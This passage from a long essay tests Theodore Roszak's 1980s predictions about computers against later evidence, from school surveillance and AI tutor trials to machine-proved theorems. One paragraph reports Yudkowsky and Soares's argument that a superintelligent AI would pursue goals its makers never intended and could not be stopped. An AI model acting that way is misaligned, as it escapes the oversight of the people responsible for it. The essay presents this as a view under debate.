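Roszak's view of information as answers to questions does not easily account for a classroom platform that records every click and pause before the teacher has asked anything. Van Dijck calls this continuous tracking without a stated purpose "dataveillance." In 1986, teachers had to watch a child to tell whether the child was paying attention.

The risk figure is a prediction, so it can be wrong about this pupil even if every fact behind it is right. Suppose 100 of a school's 1,000 pupils will fail. The software correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900, or 15 per cent. Of the 215 pupils it flags, 63 per cent would have passed. If the school moves all 215 to a slower class, some who would have passed may learn less and fail, and the software will then appear to have been right about them.

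Roszak also lacked an account of the market in such data. He wrote about companies that sold computers to schools, but here the school may also supply the company with data, because pupils' clicks can help it improve the product and sell forecasts about other children. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes an economy of this kind, in which companies treat human experience as raw material for predicting and influencing behaviour.

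People may also change themselves to suit the system. In *Normativity and Productivism*, Seron and Fynes (2026) argue that AI tools for translating sign language reduce it to a sequence of isolated gestures, although signers also convey meaning through gaze, facial grammar and rhythm. They suggest that deaf people who know what the software misses may start to sign more simply, and think more simply as a result. The first effect is plausible, since people already speak slowly and plainly to voice assistants, but the effect on thought is only a hypothesis. Roszak worried about tasks being simplified, whereas here users would be simplifying their own language.

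### Oversold or too capable?

Three recent books by AI critics each resemble a different part of Roszak's argument. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate generative AI, which produces text and images, from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to individuals. They regard generative AI as unreliable but useful. They are harsher about predictive AI, which companies sell to courts, employers and schools even though it often barely works.

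Their evidence includes a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. In it, 160 teams of researchers received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families and tried to predict how the children would be doing at 15, including their school grades. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Narayanan and Kapoor think better software will not help much, because lives depend on chance events that are in nobody's data. This objection to the pupil's risk figure is stronger than any in Roszak, since it challenges the number itself as well as the idea behind it.

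The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and describe language models as machines that extrude text without understanding it. They argue that the hype helps companies replace workers with something cheaper and worse. Of these writers, Bender and Hanna come closest to Roszak's attack on salesmen, and they share his main weakness. Even if the machines understand nothing, as Searle would agree, they may still do the work well, though the question of who profits would remain.

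In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect patterns in what people have already written and done. Someone who asks such a system what to do next will get an answer drawn from the past. Vallor's main fear is that people will come to see themselves as inferior machines and lose confidence in their own judgment, which Roszak also feared for schoolchildren. This danger might grow as the machines improve. But the metaphor fits poorly when a system finds a result that nobody had written down before.

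These similarities do not show that any of the three books draws on Roszak. Each more obviously starts from its authors' own work: Narayanan and Kapoor's studies of prediction, Bender's research on language, and Vallor's on the ethics of character.

Other critics fear AI because they expect it to be very capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. Some sceptics regard this fear as another form of hype. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) compares the hopes of Yudkowsky and his peers for immortality and limitless wealth with those of the Renaissance alchemists, who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to squander his realm's money.

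McGlynn (2026), in *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, makes a similar argument about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who told a conference in Washington that humanity had to pass through the "eye of the needle" to reach the "promised land of AI". McGlynn observes that optimists and pessimists often believe in the same promised land and disagree only about the chances of getting there. He may be right, but a forecast can sound religious and still come true. Likewise, Roszak's comparison of the word "information" with holy relics may explain the word's appeal, but it cannot show that the enthusiasts were wrong.

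Roszak belongs with the critics who think AI's intelligence is oversold. Publishers Weekly reported his view that military and industrial money had only exposed the severe limitations of AI research. On surveillance, he was closer to those who fear that computers will work too well. These views were compatible because computers can sort records without understanding them. They are harder to reconcile if machines can also reason well. Roszak criticised citizens for deferring to experts and their computers, but people have good reason to defer to a system that is usually right. He would then have needed Weizenbaum's argument that people should make some decisions themselves, however reliable the machines are.

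### The return of technocracy

In a 1986 draft review, McCarthy wrote that Roszak's vision of technocracy had dimmed along with the counterculture's prospects, leaving a moderate man with a collection of complaints. The recent revival of interest in Roszak has returned to his ideas about technocracy and largely ignored his complaints about computers and thought.

Richardson and Kramer, writing in *The Nation* in January 2025, began with the technology billionaires who had lined up at Donald Trump's second inauguration. The sight reminded them of the technocracy Roszak had described and its pursuit of "ever more extensive rational control". They also recalled his observation that Silicon Valley enthusiasts assumed industry, pushed far enough, would cure the damage it caused. They found the same belief in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where the investor Marc Andreessen argues that more technology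 can solve any material problem. They quoted a 1986 phrase of Roszak's about the hope that new products would free their users, but did not discuss his distinction between ideas and information.

There is some evidence that the pattern persists. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 and found that the executives often admitted a risk only to propose more technology as the answer. Their faith in technology generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, though some were much more cautious than others. The sample is small and the results depend on how the analyst classified each sentence, so they support Roszak's observation but don't show how common the attitude is.

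The inauguration fits Roszak's theory less well, because his technocrats were experts who claimed to stand above politics, whereas the guests were owners who had openly taken a side. Richardson and Kramer also quote his view that even without profiteering "the technocracy would remain in force". On Roszak's account, taxing a few billionaires or breaking up their companies would not solve the problem, because their replacements would carry on in much the same way.

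A long essay in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, emphasises a different side of Roszak. It presents him as a lapsed Catholic whose quarrel with scientific and technical reason grew out of a lasting spiritual hunger. As early as 1961 he scolded academic scientists for helping to build nuclear missiles. That quarrel is broader than the criticism Richardson and Kramer revive, and harder to turn into policy.

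Other critics of technocracy or the faith in machines draw on different thinkers. McGlynn turns to Mumford, and Seron and Fynes turn to Ellul and the social critic Ivan Illich. Davis (2026), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, returns to the counterculture itself. He traces the title of an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to a poem that Richard Brautigan gave away in San Francisco in 1967. The poem imagines computers and animals living in harmony, and readers still disagree about how ironic it is. Amodei's use of the title fits Roszak's argument that the counterculture always had a technophile wing.

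The American historian Jill Lepore makes the fullest recent case against rule by machines in her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which grew partly out of lectures she gave at Yale earlier that year. Simon (2026), in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, reports that she uses "artificial state" to mean the digital communication systems through which governments and companies automate and ultimately control public discussion. Cummins, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore*, summarises the process as turning people into numbers and numbers into data.

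Lepore told the journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (2026), that the book is not specifically about AI. She thinks government by machine came about largely by accident in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and that a few men who run huge corporations, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, now pursue it on purpose.

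Like Roszak, Lepore is a historian who accepts that the technology has benefits and blames citizens as well as companies. Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) reports that she acknowledges the present and potential good of AI but considers the political effects of recent technology "almost wholly malign". She told Simon that something in a person's commitment to democracy dies on the day they tweet about politics but do not vote. However, her subject is self-government, and she is less interested in whether a computer resembles a mind. She names Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) as her inspiration, so her resemblance to Roszak is not evidence that he influenced her.

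Lepore called 2026 the year of the first AI election, because voters were asking chatbots how to vote and campaigns were using AI to write targeted messages. That shows how widely people used the tools, but not how many votes they changed. She believes citizens can still take back control, and points to the growing opposition to data centres. Cummins considered the fall promised in Lepore's title "much more of a hope than a certainty". Roszak's own remedy was no more certain. In a passage that Richardson and Kramer quote, he advised people to form small communities with those they love and respect, but admitted that "nobody knows quite how it is to be done".

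## Which of Roszak's predictions held up

Events can refute only some of what Roszak wrote about computers. He was making a forecast when he doubted that home computers would be much use as sources of information. His view that schools should teach children to compare ideas was a value judgment, and his statement that information is not thought was a claim about what thinking is. He often mixed these three kinds of claim, and by 1994 he had changed his mind on some points, so the date of each claim matters.

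### Surveillance and control

In the 1985 lecture, Roszak predicted that corporations and security agencies would "usher in a new era of advanced surveillance and control" long before the personal computer could restore democratic values. The first edition of *The Cult of Information* gave examples that had already happened. Steinberg mentions two: the pollster Richard Wirthlin, whose computer analyses helped elect Ronald Reagan, and the use of stored data in Vietnam to mark villages as hostile and therefore for destruction.

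The forecast would have failed if large organisations had learned little more about people than they knew in 1985, or if the law had restricted each record to the purpose it was supplied for. A recent American case shows how easily records can be put to other uses. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service assured them that it would keep the returns confidential. In April 2025 the government agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities. According to the ruling in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the authorities asked about some 1.28 million people, a number that would have taken a very large staff to match by hand, and received addresses for about 47,000.

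In the corporate case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a January 2025 complaint that General Motors had recorded the precise location of millions of vehicles, sometimes every three seconds, along with hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The company sold the data to agencies whose reports insurers used to raise premiums or refuse cover. Many drivers thought they had signed up for a tool to improve their driving. General Motors settled and accepted a five-year ban on giving such data to those agencies.

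Roszak's forecast was right. Two cases cannot measure the trend, but few people would dispute it. But he was too pessimistic about whether it could be controlled. In November 2025 a federal judge halted the sharing of tax records because it was probably illegal, and a regulator stopped the sale of driving data. He also expected institutions to win by outspending everyone else, and did not foresee that customers would buy the monitoring equipment themselves.

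### Computers in schools

In 1984, American universities spent $1.3 billion on making their students "computer literate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* (1986). Roszak thought the skill was short-lived because each generation of machines was easier to use than the last. He told Drake that it was "propaganda of the computer industry" to say that children who missed an early start would be unemployable. The first edition also claimed that most educational software had little value, according to Publishers Weekly.

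Roszak was right about computer literacy as a skill. Almost nothing a ten-year-old learned about operating a computer in 1986 would help anyone use a phone today. Even then, people disagreed about what the skill was. McCarthy listed some who wanted children to learn the programming language BASIC, others who insisted on Logo or PROLOG, and others who only wanted children to lose their fear of the keyboard.

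Testing the charge about software requires trials that compare similar pupils with and without it. In one of the largest, which tested the hardware almost by itself, Julian Cristia and colleagues (2017, *Technology and Child Development*) followed more than 300 rural primary schools in Peru, some of which received a laptop for every child. After 15 months, the children with laptops used computers far more but did no better in mathematics or language.

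AI tutors are a harder test of Roszak's predictions because they can respond to a pupil's misunderstandings. Good evidence is scarce. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

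Three randomised trials from 2026 disagree as well:

| Trial | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*) | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*) | Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from the lessons without the tutor |
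| A US university, 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*) | Access to an AI tutor in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the class would rise to about the 60th percentile with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or fall to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37.

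Google DeepMind estimated the gain in Sierra Leone at more than a year of typical progress, which also means that pupils there usually progress slowly. The stronger students gained most, and the company was testing its own product. In Tennessee, students seldom opened the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether children will use one than of what happens when they do. Teachers led the sessions in the most successful trial, which fits Roszak's belief that teaching matters more than equipment, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show that the teachers made the difference.

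Roszak was right that the industry oversold school computing, since schools bought it decades before the evidence came in. But the trial in Sierra Leone is a counterexample to any general claim that educational software is worth little. Roszak had judged the drill programs of the 1980s, and his findings do not apply to every later product.

### The home information centre

Publishers Weekly also reports that Roszak thought the home computer as an "information center" was a chimera. He had some grounds for this in 1986. Steinberg relates that salesmen had talked middle-class families into buying microcomputers, which mostly sat unused because there was nothing sensible to do with them. Connections were expensive, and the material available through them included racist propaganda. Even McCarthy thought the scepticism was warranted, because nobody was proposing to make the texts of world literature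 accessible from people's homes.

McCarthy's complaint suggests a fair test, and Roszak's forecast fails it. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library, now gives away more than 75,000 books online. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people used the internet in 2025. More than a billion people now use AI, often to ask the kind of question they would once have taken to a reference librarian. The answers are sometimes wrong, as some encyclopedias were. The forecast fails even though most people carry their information centre in a pocket, because Roszak's doubt was not about the form the equipment would take.

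Roszak had a better case against what he described in the 1985 lecture as "electronic populism", the belief that access to the world's databases would make citizens self-reliant and eventually bring down the technocracy. People now have that access, but the technocracy remains. *The Informational Sublime* (Iliadis, 2014) supports his doubt with research by the political scientist Navid Hassanpour on the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Hassanpour argued that a sudden interruption of communications can help a revolt spread, and a survey of 740 Cairo residents found that the keenest protesters had relied on local contacts for news, while people who stayed at home had mostly used centralised outlets.

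Iliadis overstates this evidence. The centralised outlets included satellite television, so the survey did not simply compare people who used social media with people who did not. Keen protesters would also have had more contact with other protesters, whatever they thought of the internet. The findings do count against the belief Roszak attacked, that more communication automatically produces more democracy.

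By 1994 Roszak had changed his mind and hoped that libraries and free access to the internet would make computing a democratic force. He was right that libraries would provide this access, and almost every American public library now does. It is much harder to say whether it has made the country more democratic. His revised position was far better than the original one, and by adopting it he in effect admitted that the democratic potential he had dismissed was real.

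### Data glut and productivity

Roszak wrote in 1986 that "it would be a great loss" if the cult of information "blunted" people's creative powers. This sentence, quoted in MIT Technology Review, is a warning rather than a prediction. The claim that data glut "may even hinder" productivity, from the University of California Press summary of the 1994 edition, is just as cautious. Almost no evidence could disprove claims this hedged, so it is more useful to test stronger versions of them, namely that more information does not improve people's judgment and that computers make people less productive.

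The psychologist Paul Slovic had tested the first of these in 1973. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races using the 5 facts about the horses they considered most useful, then 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose. The sample was very small and racing is unusually hard to predict, but this is just what Roszak meant by a glut. More data and computing have steadily improved predictions in fields where the extra facts are relevant, such as weather forecasting.

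The bolder claim about productivity began to look wrong almost as soon as the revised edition came out. American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s. From the mid-1990s it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade, and economists attributed much of the acceleration to computers. Growth then slowed again, so computers did not guarantee a permanent improvement, but these figures are no evidence that they made the economy as a whole less productive.

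A newer survey offers Roszak some support. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

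A backlog can grow even when more work gets done. Suppose scientists in a laboratory think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8, so their backlog grows by 2. With AI they think of 20 and test 12. They are testing 50% more, but the backlog now grows by 8 a month. The survey relies on scientists' accounts of their own work, so it cannot show whether this is happening, but it does show that saving time at one stage does not necessarily clear the backlog at the next.

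Roszak thought that heaps of facts would crowd out ideas, but these scientists have more ideas than they can test. His general point, that more information does not by itself bring better thinking, has held up well. He also suggested that more information might lower productivity, which may be true of a particular office or laboratory, but the broad record is against it.

### Theories and master ideas

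Roszak told Drake that the attempt to build a machine equal to the human mind was "a hopeless one". According to the publisher's synopsis of the first edition, computers cannot develop great scientific theories, master ideas or even refute bad ones. These claims rested on Roszak's belief that progress comes from the mind's "astonishing capacity to create beyond what it intends", a phrase Iliadis quotes.

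The AI that Roszak knew consisted largely of rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose infections, had several hundred. One of them was roughly that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is fairly strong evidence that it is a streptococcus. A doctor had to supply each rule and a programmer had to enter it. Roszak accurately described such a system as "a clever compilation of many doctors' experiences", and it was reasonable to doubt that it would discover anything the doctors did not know.

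Today's systems learn instead. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training it reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its error is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit when p is ½ and 3 bits when p is ⅛. The training program then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error L:

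w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this a huge number of times. Developers then train the model further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to a correct answer. They don't write rules for particular subjects, such as streptococci, at either stage.

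The prediction error is Shannon's measure, which Roszak distrusted because it ignores meaning. He was right that it does. But a model can reduce the error only so far by learning spelling and grammar. Following a proof, for example, helps it predict the last line. Shannon's measure has therefore turned out to be useful for building machines that handle meaningful text, which Roszak's account gave no reason to expect.

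His forecast for medicine has also held up poorly. He expected entrusting patients to an expert system to be a disaster. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with a machine-learning system found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Radiologists still made the decisions, so nobody had entrusted patients to a machine in the way he feared.

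Mathematics is the hardest test, because a proof is either valid or not. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project (2026) noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code for checking the proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

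One group of results concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in medical scanners, music files and many other things. Since 1965 the standard method for n data points has needed about n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described new algorithms that need very slightly fewer, both for this and for multiplying whole numbers. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the best possible method for the transform takes about n√(log n) operations, in a standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reported that Lean had checked this proof too. For a million data points, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million, but both figures leave out constant factors, which can decide whether a method is faster in practice.

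The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function equals zero only on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some well-understood cases. If he was right, the prime numbers stay about as close to their expected frequency as possible.

These results refute Roszak's claim where it covers proofs and algorithms. They also refute the statement that computers cannot overturn bad ideas, at least in mathematics. David Harvey (2026) wrote in a note on the multiplication algorithm that specialists had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. That idea had guided a good deal of research, and a machine showed that it was false.

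Theories are a less clear case. A theorem answers an existing question, whereas Darwin's theory of natural selection changed which questions biologists thought worth asking. Riemann posed the hypothesis and people chose the 4,000 problems, so the autumn's results do not show a machine producing a theory on Darwin's scale. But mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to solve an old problem, and a proof that took 167 years to find may well contain some that others will build on. There is no longer much reason to believe Roszak's claim that computers could not do this.

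Roszak's claim about conviction has survived because it was not a forecast, and the mathematical results could not have confirmed or refuted it. No theorem shows that people are owed equal treatment, and a model might write an excellent defence of equality without caring about it.

### Is the book dated?

Readers have said for years that the book is dated. One reviewer on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing called the 1986 edition "hopelessly out of date" on the developments of its day and wished that Roszak had replaced the chapters on particular cases with more philosophy. The philosopher Gareth Southwell, also reviewing it there, agreed that it had dated but found its core argument sound.

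Roszak's account of surveillance is dated only in its examples. Richardson and Kramer were able to use his view of corporate power in 2025 with hardly any adjustment, drawing on the political side of his work that the first reviewer would have cut. BASIC and the drill programs have disappeared from schools, as he said would happen to computer literacy. His questions about who is selling and what the pupil learns apply unchanged to AI tutors, though answering them will require newer evidence.

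Roszak's pages on the home computer were wrong, and his considered view is in the 1994 edition. Data glut has changed form since 1986, when people paid to retrieve facts and then had to sort them. Software now does much of the sorting, and people have to check whether it did so correctly.

The chapters on AI have dated most. Even Southwell thought Roszak had in places underestimated how far computing might develop. Southwell's remark that no computer yet had the common sense to come in out of the rain applied only to the machines of the day, whereas Roszak took thirty years of broken promises as grounds for ruling out better ones.
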